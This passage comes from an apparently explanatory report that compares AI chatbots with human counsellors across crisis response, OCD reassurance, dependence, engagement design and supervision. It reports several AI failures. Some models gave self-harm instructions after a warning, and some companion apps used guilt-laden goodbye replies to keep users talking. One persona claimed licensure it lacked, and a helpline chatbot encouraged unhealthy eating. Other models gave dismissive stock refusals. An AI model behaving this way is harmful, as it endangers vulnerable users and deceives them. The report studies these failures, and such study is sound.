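This comes closest to what a counsellor does, since Martin consents in advance, a human makes the decision and somebody may turn up. But he has to set it up beforehand, and the obvious person to nominate is his sister, who has stopped ringing. The message would tell her that suicide had come up but give no details from the chat, so she wouldn't know to take away the tablets. An hour is also a long time if he has them in his hand. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the feature is not an emergency service.

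Parents can get similar alerts about a teenager's linked account. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that these alerts did not work as intended.

Human services can also send emergency help without the person's agreement. Some hotlines call the police if they think a suicide is imminent. Saltz and Leibowicz report that this can be dangerous for people from minorities at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a hospital against their will. A chatbot would have even less information than a hotline worker who has heard the caller's voice, and it may not know where its user is.

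### How models handle crises now

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues gave five models about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets. Each model answered every message three times. GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a protocol that psychologists and other experts designed.

Between 0.26% and 2.79% of each model's replies were harmful. These figures look low partly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. For messages about self-harm, the share of harmful replies was 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast, 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout and 2.9% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 nano's share did not exceed 1.2% in any category.

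These were mostly small or fast models from 2024 and 2025, so the kinds of failure are more useful now than the failure rates. The models often missed danger when a user asked for information instead of describing distress. One user asked whether they could hurt themselves without feeling pain, and GPT-4o mini answered as if this were a biology question. Grok 4 Fast often began with a warning and then gave the dangerous instructions. GPT-4o mini also had a stock reply in which it apologised, said it couldn't provide the help the person needed, and told them to see a professional. This reply was safe in a narrow sense but typically scored only 3.

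Axios' *Study* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most still helped too readily with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. They also increasingly offered support and harmful material in the same reply, which would pass a test that only checks for a hotline number.

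*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and decided what a good final reply should contain. The table shows how much of that content the models' replies included, weighted by importance.

| What the reply should do | Typical model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98% | 99% |
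| Avoid harmful content | 95% | 97% |
| Engage with compassion | 85% | 97% |
| Recognise the crisis | 83% | 93% |
| Give resources the person can act on | 70% | 87% |
| De-escalate | 46% | 75% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8% | 85% |

Models usually avoid making a crisis worse, but they are much less reliable at taking steps that might help. Even when a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one of the clinicians' practical steps 35.3% of the time. In a sample of 200 conversations with a missed step, 94.5% still mentioned some route to a human, although sometimes only in an earlier reply. For example, a model could give Martin a crisis line but ignore the tablets.

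Models also did little better as the danger became more urgent, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting. One model's service returned nothing in 34% of conversations where the user was escalating but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, so its filter was probably reacting to the wrong signal.

The top scores should be discounted somewhat because longer replies earned more points. The leading model, Muse Spark 1.2, typically wrote 747 words per reply, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. Some of the extra text may be a useful safety plan, but a person in crisis may not read it all.

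Longer conversations seem harder for models to handle than single messages. In Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer exchanges. The company Mpathic tested six models on 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or developed slowly. The risk in Martin's message about the tablets is fairly subtle. Delusions can add to the difficulty, since they made several weaker models less likely to intervene.

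### False alarms when the danger is rare

Automated systems trigger Claude's banner and send ChatGPT conversations to reviewers. They have to find a small number of people among very many users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how small that number is.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
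| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figure for suicide covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. 0.15% of about 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that these October 2025 estimates could change materially as its methods improve, because small errors have a large effect when counting something so rare.

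The same arithmetic makes false alarms unavoidable. If 0.15% of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, that is 1,500 people. The accuracy figures in this example are invented, but the classifier would be a good one at either setting.

| For every million users | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 1,500 it detects | 95% | 60% |
| Share of everyone else it wrongly flags | 1% | 0.05% |
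| People it correctly flags | 1,425 | 900 |
| People it misses | 75 | 600 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 499 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 12% | 64% |

The sensitive setting correctly classifies 99% of the people who show no signs, but produces seven false alarms for every correct flag. The strict setting avoids most of these false alarms but misses 600 people. Better classifiers would reduce both kinds of error, but someone would still have to choose which kind to make more often.

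The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. An unnecessary banner only briefly annoys the user, so a company can use the sensitive setting. Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. An unnecessary message to Martin's sister would frighten her and might stop him confiding in anyone again, and an unnecessary police visit could be much worse. These responses need a stricter threshold and a human check, as in Trusted Contact. But at the sensitive setting, 800 million users would generate more than nine million flags a week, so a small team of reviewers could keep up only if the feature covered far fewer people or the classifier were much stricter.

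A classifier can correctly flag someone for talking about suicide without predicting whether they will die by it. Litman's estimate still applies to the people it flags, which is another reason to prefer responses that do little harm if the person was never going to act.

### Whether referral drives people away

A model that mentions a hotline whenever someone sounds sad may drive away the people who most need support. Someone who has confided only in a chatbot may hear "please contact a professional" as a polite way of ending the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself harm them, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues think that stock replies may discourage people from seeking help in future.

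This concern is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues scored replies without involving users, so they couldn't observe whether anyone left. *DistressBench* counts a missing referral as a failure but can't detect whether a referral makes a user leave. Clinicians also don't fully agree on what makes a good reply, and those who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. AI companies could do much to settle the question by varying how and when their models offer help, then measuring whether users contact a service and whether they keep talking to the model.

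Until then, it makes sense to separate the offer of help from the end of the conversation. Claude's banner does this fairly well, because the model can keep responding to what the person said, and the banner stays away for about two hours after it appears. Within the conversation, a specific offer is also less likely to feel like a dismissal than a general one. A model could reply to Martin:

> "I'm glad you told me about the tablets. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight? If you are, please ring 999 now. If you're not sure, Samaritans will answer at this hour, and I can help you text a neighbour to come and take the tablets. You can keep talking to me while you decide."

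If he refuses to ring because he thinks they'll send the police, the model should take this seriously instead of repeating the number. It can explain that helplines generally keep calls confidential except when someone is in immediate and serious danger, and that he can ask about the policy before he says anything else. It shouldn't promise that nobody will intervene. If he still won't ring, it can go back to discussing the neighbour and the tablets.

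## Continuity, dependence and reassurance

If Martin gets through the night with the tablets, he will see his counsellor on Thursday. She can tell whether he looks better than last week, and if he is angry with her for involving his GP, they can talk it through. Later she will deliberately do less, leaving him to plan his own weeknights and just asking how they went, and eventually they will stop meeting. A chatbot can talk to Martin far more often than she can, but it may not have access to last week's conversation, and ordinary chats aren't planned with the aim of eventually stopping.

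### What repeated meetings add

Meeting regularly gives a counsellor and client time to build and repair a working alliance. *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) defines a rupture as a strain in the bond or a breakdown in working together. In a confrontation rupture, a client might tell his counsellor that she is useless. In a withdrawal rupture, he might say "fine" and talk about football for forty minutes. *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture* says a therapist can repair a rupture by acknowledging the problem, explaining the reason for a task, finding out what is getting in the way, and changing the plan.

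The table shows how closely each of these is associated with the outcome of therapy. The alliance figure comes from *Psychotherapy Works*, and *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* summarises the two reviews of repair.

| What researchers measured | Correlation with a good outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger alliance | .28 | 295 studies |
| More, or more intense, ruptures | -.21 | 4 studies, 301 clients |
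| Rupture repair, earlier review | .24 | 3 studies, 148 clients |
| Rupture repair, later review | .29 | 11 studies, 1,314 clients |

The alliance predicts outcome about as well as empathy does, but as with empathy, it is unclear whether it causes the improvement. Clients who are already improving may think more highly of their therapist. Those who trust people easily may also form good alliances and recover quickly for other reasons, and not all the studies account for this. In *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial*, some of the clients' alliance ratings correlated with how depressed they were at the end, but none significantly predicted how much they had improved.

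Following the same patient from week to week gives better evidence, because it removes fixed differences between people. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* describes such an analysis of the first seven sessions. A stronger alliance and milder symptoms were linked in both directions over time, so the alliance probably helps somewhat and also benefits from recovery. Something else, such as a good week at work, could still improve both.

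A chatbot can apologise as soon as Martin complains, but an apology doesn't always repair the rupture. If he objects that it keeps asking about his sister, a sycophantic model will say sorry and drop the subject. His counsellor might apologise for pressing him and then explain why she thinks his sister matters. A withdrawal rupture is even harder for a chatbot to repair, because Martin closes the app instead of complaining.

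### Help in a single contact

Many human services help people they never meet again, so continuity can't be essential to every benefit. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews nine studies of crisis lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the call. The studies measured distress in different ways. People also tend to call when they feel worst, so some callers would have felt better a few hours later anyway.

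The benefit of a good crisis call may not last without further help. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 654 American callers whom a crisis line had referred to health care. When researchers rang them about two weeks later, 41.9% had followed up the referral. Callers who weren't already in treatment were much less likely to have done so (26.1%) than those who were (76.7%). In *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, a Chinese hotline kept in touch with 1,656 young people at high risk, and 16.8% of them harmed themselves with suicidal intent or attempted suicide within a year.

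Single-session interventions are structured programmes meant to help in one meeting. Their designers assume many patients won't come back (Northwestern University, 2025). *Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement* (2025) covers 24 reviews and 415 trials. Twenty of the reviews found a benefit, and the average effect was 0.25 standard deviations. The Mental Elf, a research blog, compares this with 0.34 for therapy over many sessions. The gap is smaller than one might expect, but the two figures come from different patients and problems, and the four reviews that directly compared single with multiple sessions had conflicting findings about which was better.

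Most of those single sessions involved a human helper. *Self‐administered single‐session interventions for mental health in young people* (Ball, Meiser‐Stedman and colleagues, 2026) looked at programmes that young people completed alone, which is closer to using a chatbot. The effects were smaller for depression (0.11) than for anxiety (0.24), and varied so much between trials that a new programme might do nothing.

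Doctors also give brief advice about drinking, usually in one to five sessions of between five minutes and an hour. *Brief Interventions in Primary Care* (Beyer, Lynch and Kaner, 2018) reports that a year later patients were drinking 20 grams of alcohol a week less than comparison groups, or about a pint of beer. Digital programmes reduced drinking by about as much (23 grams). But advice can be too brief to help. *Effectiveness of screening and ultra-brief intervention for hazardous drinking in primary care* (Kariyama and colleagues, 2025) tested a leaflet and less than a minute of advice on 1,133 patients at 40 Japanese clinics. Six months later, those who had received the advice were drinking no less than those who had only answered questions about their drinking.

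The more successful programmes each have a narrow aim, such as one habit or one fear. According to ACAMH (2026), a British child mental health charity, a single session teaches something specific, offers a clear framework and gets the person to apply it immediately. The person leaves with a next step that doesn't depend on the helper. A session for Martin might cover only Tuesday evenings, have him choose between two plans, and end when he has texted the café to book a table. It shouldn't explore his marriage, because nobody will be there next week to help him with any distress that causes.

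A model could probably run a session like that well, but many people who confide in a general assistant use it differently. They come back night after night, chat with no particular aim, and stop when they fall asleep. They get the frequent contact of a long treatment, but nobody tracks how it is going.

### The same question every evening

Frequent contact is most harmful when it sustains the problem. For example, Leah feels a bump at a roundabout while driving home from work.

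| Evening | Leah asks | The assistant replies | Her relief lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | "Could I have hit a cyclist?" | "You'd almost certainly have noticed. It was probably a pothole." | Until bedtime |
| Tuesday | "Would I have noticed in the dark?" | "Very likely. You'd have heard and felt it." | An hour |
| Wednesday | "There's a scratch on the bumper. Is that from a bike?" | "Scratches like that usually come from car parks." | Ten minutes |
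| Thursday | "What if they couldn't call for help?" | "Somebody would have found them, and the police would be asking for witnesses." | Hardly at all |

If Leah has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), this series of replies may be making her worse, even though each one is kind and reasonable and a friend would probably have said the same. People with OCD have intrusive thoughts (obsessions) and do things to relieve the distress (compulsions). Each answer brings Leah brief relief, so she learns that she needed it to feel safe and never finds out that the doubt would have faded without it. In exposure and response prevention, the best supported psychological treatment, people face what triggers the doubt and then don't check or ask.

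*Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2017) distinguishes seeking reassurance from seeking support. A person seeking reassurance wants to feel more certain that they are safe from harm, while a person seeking support wants help coping with distress. Leah's question about the scratch is a request for reassurance. "I'm frightened and I don't know how to get through this evening" would be a request for support, and answering it doesn't treat the cyclist as a real possibility.

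Relatives often get drawn into answering. In *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, 16 of 17 studies found that people had more severe OCD when their relatives went along with their symptoms more, for instance by joining in rituals. This may partly be because it is harder to refuse someone with severe OCD. But relatives get tired, hesitate and eventually say no. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that a chatbot removes these limits. Leah can rephrase her question until the answer fits her exact fear, and ask again at three in the morning. Zaboski and colleagues stress that nobody has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with treatment.

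Barkhuff (2026) read 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI for *Reassurance Robots*. In about 30, people described using AI for compulsions, such as asking for reassurance, confessing, or having it make decisions. One person had started taking their questions to ChatGPT instead of friends, and suspected the friends now thought their OCD had improved. Others begged for help to stop, though one said AI reassurance always ended the spiral. Posts like these can't show how common the problem is or whether AI caused it.

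Safety tests can easily miss harm that builds up over several chats. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with different psychiatric vulnerabilities. The chatbots' replies raised the least concern when the user had OCD, except when that user sought dependence on the chatbot or help with something risky. Replies to requests for reassurance also scored as fairly safe. But each conversation lasted at most ten turns. Each of Leah's four chats would have passed this kind of test, because the harm comes from the four chats together.

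### What a model can see

On Thursday evening, what the assistant notices depends on what it has kept.

| What the assistant has | What it knows about Leah | How it is likely to reply |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | A driver is worried about a bump | With a calm explanation, as on Monday |
| Memory of earlier chats | She worries about driving, and detailed answers calm her | With a more detailed and personal explanation |
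| Memory and a pattern check | She has asked about the same fear four times, and the answers haven't settled it | By naming the pattern and offering support |

Memory alone may make things worse, because it helps the model fit its reassurance to Leah. The useful part is the check, which compares a new question with earlier ones and looks at what happened after each answer. The assistant could then say:

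> "You've asked about this journey every evening since Monday, and the answers seem to help for less time each night. I don't think another answer would help. Not knowing feels horrible, so shall we work out how to get through the next half hour without looking at the car again? If other worries keep coming back like this, it would be worth seeing a therapist who treats OCD."

Simply refusing to answer would be a mistake. Halldorsson and Salkovskis warn that withholding reassurance can provoke strong reactions, and compare it to "turning water off in obsessional washers". One of Barkhuff's posters had turned to AI because they feared hurting themselves without it. Offering support instead seems sensible, but it may need explaining. Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed ten people with health anxiety and none reported seeking support, so some users may not recognise it as help.

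One changed reply may be enough to alter the rest of a conversation. *Is AI making your crisis worse?* (Goichman-Magril, 2026) reports that when Weilnhammer's team replaced a single chatbot reply at the point where a simulated chat was getting worse, the chatbot's later replies improved too. Nobody has shown the same effect for a worry that returns over weeks.

A pattern check will also be wrong sometimes. Leah deserves a proper answer on Monday, and a new one on Thursday if the police have appealed for witnesses. A diabetic who asks about blood sugar every day may just be following a care plan. Zaboski and colleagues suggest looking at how a person knows when to stop. Someone using AI for a task stops when the task is done, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. A model could ask Leah what she would do differently if it answered again. If she says "nothing,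 I'd just feel better", another explanation probably won't help.

Patients can also instruct a chatbot not to reassure them. Zaboski and colleagues point out that models follow such instructions imperfectly, and that a distressed person can open a new chat without them. Testing whether the instructions still work could become another compulsion.

All of this requires a record of someone's private fears. General chatbots may not have the privacy protections of a clinic, and companies often don't state how long they keep what people type. For someone with OCD, the record can become a new obsession. One of Barkhuff's posters had found relief in confessing to ChatGPT, then panicked because they had deleted the email address they needed to log in and erase the chats.

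A developer could reduce the privacy risk by storing much less. To spot Leah's pattern, the assistant needs only a note that she has asked about one driving incident four times this week, and it could delete the note after a month. Even this note would suggest a possible disorder to anyone who shared her laptop, so she should be able to refuse it from the start, and to see and erase it if she allows it.

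### Heavy use, loneliness and reliance

People can come to rely on a chatbot for reasons other than reassurance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of extended use, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

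People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, saw less of other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after adjusting for how they had started. The links were small, and the strongest was with emotional dependence. The headlines about loneliness mostly rest on this result, but participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a time, and someone having a lonely month may well talk for longer. The researchers could assign voice and topic, and the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), sets out questions about both.

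The randomised comparisons are less alarming. Both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than text, although these advantages faded among heavy users. People assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence, which doesn't fit the assumption that talking about feelings makes people dependent. Across the whole study, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so the results may not apply to someone who talks to a companion all evening.

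A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed people who had chosen to use Character.AI, where users chat with fictional characters and other personas. It surveyed 1,182 users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later and told it more about themselves. Users who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people in person had lower wellbeing.

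By this route, a user one standard deviation higher in chatbot use would be only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in wellbeing. The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so a user whose friends had moved away might have turned to the chatbot afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't return, and those who fared best or worst may have been among them.

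Some findings point the other way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Many users also get something they value from companions. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of companion users who were both less lonely and more likely to have problems controlling their use.

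Together, the studies suggest that daily use does little harm to most people and that a minority come to rely on chatbots heavily. They don't establish whether heavy use makes people lonely. Researchers could help answer this by randomly assigning some willing heavy users a lower usage limit for a month, then checking whether they see more of other people or just feel worse.

### Endings and engagement

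Counsellors limit contact on purpose. Martin's counsellor sees him for fifty minutes a week, which leaves him six days to try things without her. She would count it as a success if he no longer needed her, so when he has managed a month of weeknights on his own, they agree on a last session.

A company that earns money or attention from frequent use has a reason to keep people coming back. *Bridging the gap* reports that the median therapy app keeps 4% of its users after 15 days. A designer of single sessions sees such figures as a reason to make the first visit useful, but a product manager may respond by sending more notifications. Training can add to the pressure, since people say they are more likely to return to a chatbot that takes their side.

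Some products discourage users from ending even a single chat. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used manipulative replies when people said goodbye. The replies included appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and descriptions of physically holding the user back. They kept people talking for longer, and a counsellor who used them would be exploiting her client.

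A private counsellor also has a conflict of interest, because she loses income when a client leaves. But her supervisor may ask why the work is continuing, and the client can see that he is paying for another hour.

*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is one person's account of using ChatGPT during three years of panic attacks. It proposes "closure" as a design aim, meaning that the chatbot helps the person stop checking their body or asking for reassurance. Continued use could mean that the fear is unresolved, and leaving the chat could be a good result. A company with this aim would track whether, over the next three months, Leah asks about accidents less often and drives home by her usual route. It would treat time spent in the app as a good sign only if both were improving.

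A chat can end simply. Once Martin has a plan for Tuesday, the assistant can say that this seems a good place to stop, suggest he tell his sister about the plan, and not ask another question, though he can carry on if he wants.

Sometimes the company ends a user's relationship with an AI companion. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes users of the companion app Replika who felt intense loss when a change in policy or software altered their companion or ended the relationship. A counsellor who moves away gives clients notice, talks with them about the ending and suggests another counsellor. A company that retires a companion could at least give users several weeks' warning and let them keep their conversations.

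### People with no other support

Limits look different to someone who has nobody else. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a global median of 13 mental health workers for every 100,000 people. Kim, Ryu and Chibanda (2023) write in *Effectiveness of single-session therapy for adult common mental disorders* that more than half of people with these disorders don't get proper treatment. So for many users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot at one in the morning is no support at all.

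A woman caring for a husband with dementia, for example, may be unable to leave the house in the evenings and may talk to a chatbot for an hour after he goes to bed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, less time with people explained most of the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, and she already has little such time to lose. A fixed twenty-minute limit would cut short her only conversation of the day to prevent a harm that may not apply to her. She may be better off with the chatbot even if she depends on it.

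Some people have no other support, which is a good argument against setting time limits for everyone. It is a weaker argument against limiting what the chatbot does, because these people are also the least likely to have someone who notices when it is harming them. A woman who asks every night whether she gave her husband the right pills needs a pill organiser and perhaps a pharmacist's number more than another reassuring answer. If the chatbot tells her that it understands her better than her friends do, she may stop returning their calls.

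Zaboski and colleagues similarly recommend that clinicians target patients' compulsive uses of AI and leave the helpful ones alone. For the carer, the chatbot could stay available for as long as she likes, without discouraging other relationships, and occasionally ask about the people she used to see. If a carers' group starts meeting on Wednesday mornings, the chatbot can help her find someone to sit with her husband.

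## Supervision and accountability

Martin's counsellor has a supervisor who might notice if she comforts him too readily, and a client she harms can complain about her or sue. No supervisor reads Martin's chats with a general assistant, and courts are still deciding who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes.

### An hour with a supervisor

Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, use a definition in which the counsellor offers "an account or recording of her work", reflects on it, and receives feedback and sometimes guidance. An hour spent on Martin might go like this:

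1. The counsellor describes the case. Martin is drinking less but still hasn't rung his sister.
2. They listen to part of last week's session. The supervisor hears the counsellor say "She's treated you terribly", which she had left out of her account.
3. They discuss why she said it, and she practises asking Martin what his sister might have been thinking.
4. They decide whether the work should go on. The supervisor may advise her to send Martin to a doctor first, and can usually insist on it if she is a trainee.

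Session recordings matter in supervision because a counsellor can't report a habit she hasn't noticed. Some supervisors watch sessions live and send written advice to a screen that only the therapist can see. A second model did a similar job for MIBot by checking its replies before smokers saw them.

### Better therapists, but perhaps not better clients

Supervision seems to make therapists better at their work, but the evidence that clients benefit is weak. Schreyer and colleagues found 32 studies and could pool the results of 13. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Passive controls are comparison groups that got no active alternative, such as therapists without supervision.

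| Outcome | Compared with all controls | Compared with passive controls |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists' competence | 0.47 higher (not significant) | 0.95 higher |
| Working alliance | 0.52 higher (not significant) | 1.12 higher |
| Clients' symptoms | 0.24 lower (not significant) | 0.28 lower (not significant) |

The overall effects are modest partly because many control groups also had supervision, of a slightly different kind. The large gains over passive controls come from only three comparisons for competence and four for alliance. Schreyer and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for all three outcomes.

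Some trials may have missed a benefit of supervision to clients. In one, therapists discussed only a randomly chosen group of their patients in supervision, but they could use the same advice with the others, which would reduce any difference between the groups. In another, patients did about as well whether their therapists had no supervision or supervision that included listening to recordings, possibly because the listening left less time to discuss the cases.

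These studies also provide little evidence on whether supervisors catch rare, serious mistakes. The therapists gave an average of about six sessions during the research, so few such mistakes could have happened in either group. An AI company could reasonably ask for better evidence before copying supervision in full, but it still needs some way to find the mistakes that users don't report.

### What accountability adds

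Supervision tries to improve the counsellor's work while she is doing it. Accountability lets other people act if she does it badly.

| | A licensed American therapist | A general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A state board checks her training and can stop her practising | Nobody licenses the model |
| Confidentiality | She must keep what clients tell her private, with some legal exceptions | The company's privacy policy and general privacy law apply |
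| Warning | She may have to act if a client threatens somebody | Courts haven't settled whether the company must |
| Complaints | A client can complain to the board without suing | A user can write to the company or a regulator |
| Liability | A client can sue for malpractice, and her insurer usually pays | A user can sue the company, but the law is unsettled |

To win a malpractice case, a client must show that the therapist fell below the standard of a competent professional and that this caused the harm. Most unhappy clients could not prove this. But the possibility of a claim gives therapists a reason to keep notes, consult their supervisors and refer people they can't help.

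The duty to warn comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone their patient threatens. Many states have since adopted some version of it. A similar question is now before a federal court in Florida, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn.

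A chatbot can also claim credentials that nobody has checked. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues describe a Character.AI persona called "Therapist" that claimed to be a licensed counsellor trained in CBT. The persona, which had held more than 40.1 million conversations, came with a small notice telling users to treat everything it said as fiction.

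### Fifteen ethical risks

Iftikhar and colleagues' main study (2025) followed seven trained peer counsellors for 18 months as they wrote prompts to make models deliver CBT. The peer counsellors tried the prompts on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model answered clients' messages from published transcripts. The researchers compared the counsellors' and psychologists' observations with professional codes, mainly that of the American Psychological Association (APA), and identified 15 risks in five categories. Most of the risks have a fairly clear cause, though the researchers didn't sort them by cause.

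| Group | Risks | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method to everybody; dismissing the person's experience | Poor technique |
| Poor collaboration | Lecturing; imposing solutions; validating harmful beliefs; wrongly blaming people for their problems | Poor technique |
| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand; posing as a companion | A human technique that becomes misleading when a machine uses it |
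| Unfair discrimination | Gender, cultural and religious bias | Training data and content filters |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Relying on users to spot mistakes; mishandling crises; not recognising its own limits; abandoning people | Missing safeguards |

Eight of the 15 risks come from the technique. One model, for example, kept labelling completely different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. A better model could avoid much of this without a supervisor, and current ones probably do. The study tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku, all from 2024 or earlier.

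Better replies can't fully remove the four safety risks. In one simulated session, a client wrote at 3:30 a.m. that they felt lonely, and the model answered that it was "unable to provide the help that you need". A trainee who felt unable to help could have asked her supervisor to take over. A model that recognises its limits also needs somebody who can take over.

Reflective listening depends on users correcting mistakes, and the study gives reason to doubt that they will. The peer counsellors could correct a model because they knew what good counselling looked like, but someone who has never had counselling may assume that being lectured is a normal part of it.

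The biases are hard to spot in a single conversation. A peer counsellor found that messages describing a woman as the perpetrator of abuse often triggered a warning, while similar messages about a man didn't. A user who got the warning could not have known about the difference.

The study doesn't establish how often each problem occurs, or whether human counsellors would have done better. It also covered only one platform and mainly one kind of therapy. It is therefore more useful as a list of problems for reviewers to look for than as a description of today's models.

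### The same mistake in ten million conversations

A counsellor's bad habit affects only her own clients. Suppose a helper wrongly blames an absent relative in 2% of conversations. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| | One counsellor | 10,000 counsellors with different habits | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 1,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Conversations with a mistake | 20 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
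| Chance that a second opinion repeats the mistake | 2% | 2% | 90% |
| Mistakes that survive if everyone gets a second opinion | Fewer than 1 | 4,000 | 180,000 |
| Mistakes a year that correcting one helper prevents | 20 | 20 | 200,000 |

The model makes mistakes no more often than the counsellors do, but its mistakes are harder for users to avoid. A client who doubts one counsellor can ask another, who probably has different faults, whereas a user who opens a new chat gets the same model again. Switching to another company's model may not help much either if both companies trained their models to please similar raters.

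However, the model is much easier to correct. Changing the habits of 10,000 counsellors could take years, while a company can update a model for everyone at once. The company can also search for the mistake, because each chat produces a full transcript, whereas most counselling sessions leave only the counsellor's notes. Iftikhar and colleagues mention an American eating disorders charity that replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot, then suspended the chatbot five days later because it had encouraged unhealthy eating.

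An update can spread a new mistake just as quickly, and it doesn't reach copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The company also has to look at the transcripts, which raises the question of who should read them.

### Substitutes for a supervisor

Clinicians could read a random sample of chats, which works well for finding common faults. If a model wrongly blames relatives in 2% of conversations, a sample of 500 should contain about ten examples. But if one chat in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 chats to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, although 10 million chats would contain about 1,000. At 15 minutes a chat, reading 30,000 would take four people about a year. Software could select suspicious chats for clinicians to read, but they would not see dangerous advice in chats it failed to select.

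Reviewing chats also reduces users' privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review conversations without users' consent. Counsellors also discuss clients with supervisors, but they normally tell clients this at the start. An AI company could ask for permission separately from its terms of service, although the people with the most sensitive problems may be the ones who refuse.

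Incident reports can reveal cases that a random sample would miss, especially if relatives and doctors can submit them as well as users. But someone has to recognise the harm before they can report it. A user who cuts off his sister after a chatbot takes his side against her will probably think it gave him good advice.

An outside auditor is more independent than a company's own staff. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that a new California law, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. California has also joined Connecticut and Virginia in setting up a state-recognised system of AI auditing. But an audit covers a product at one point in time, and the company may replace the model a month later.

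Companies can also release a new model in stages, perhaps to 1% of users at first, and compare those users with everybody else. This limits the damage from mistakes that show up quickly. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, so a two-week trial would probably miss it.

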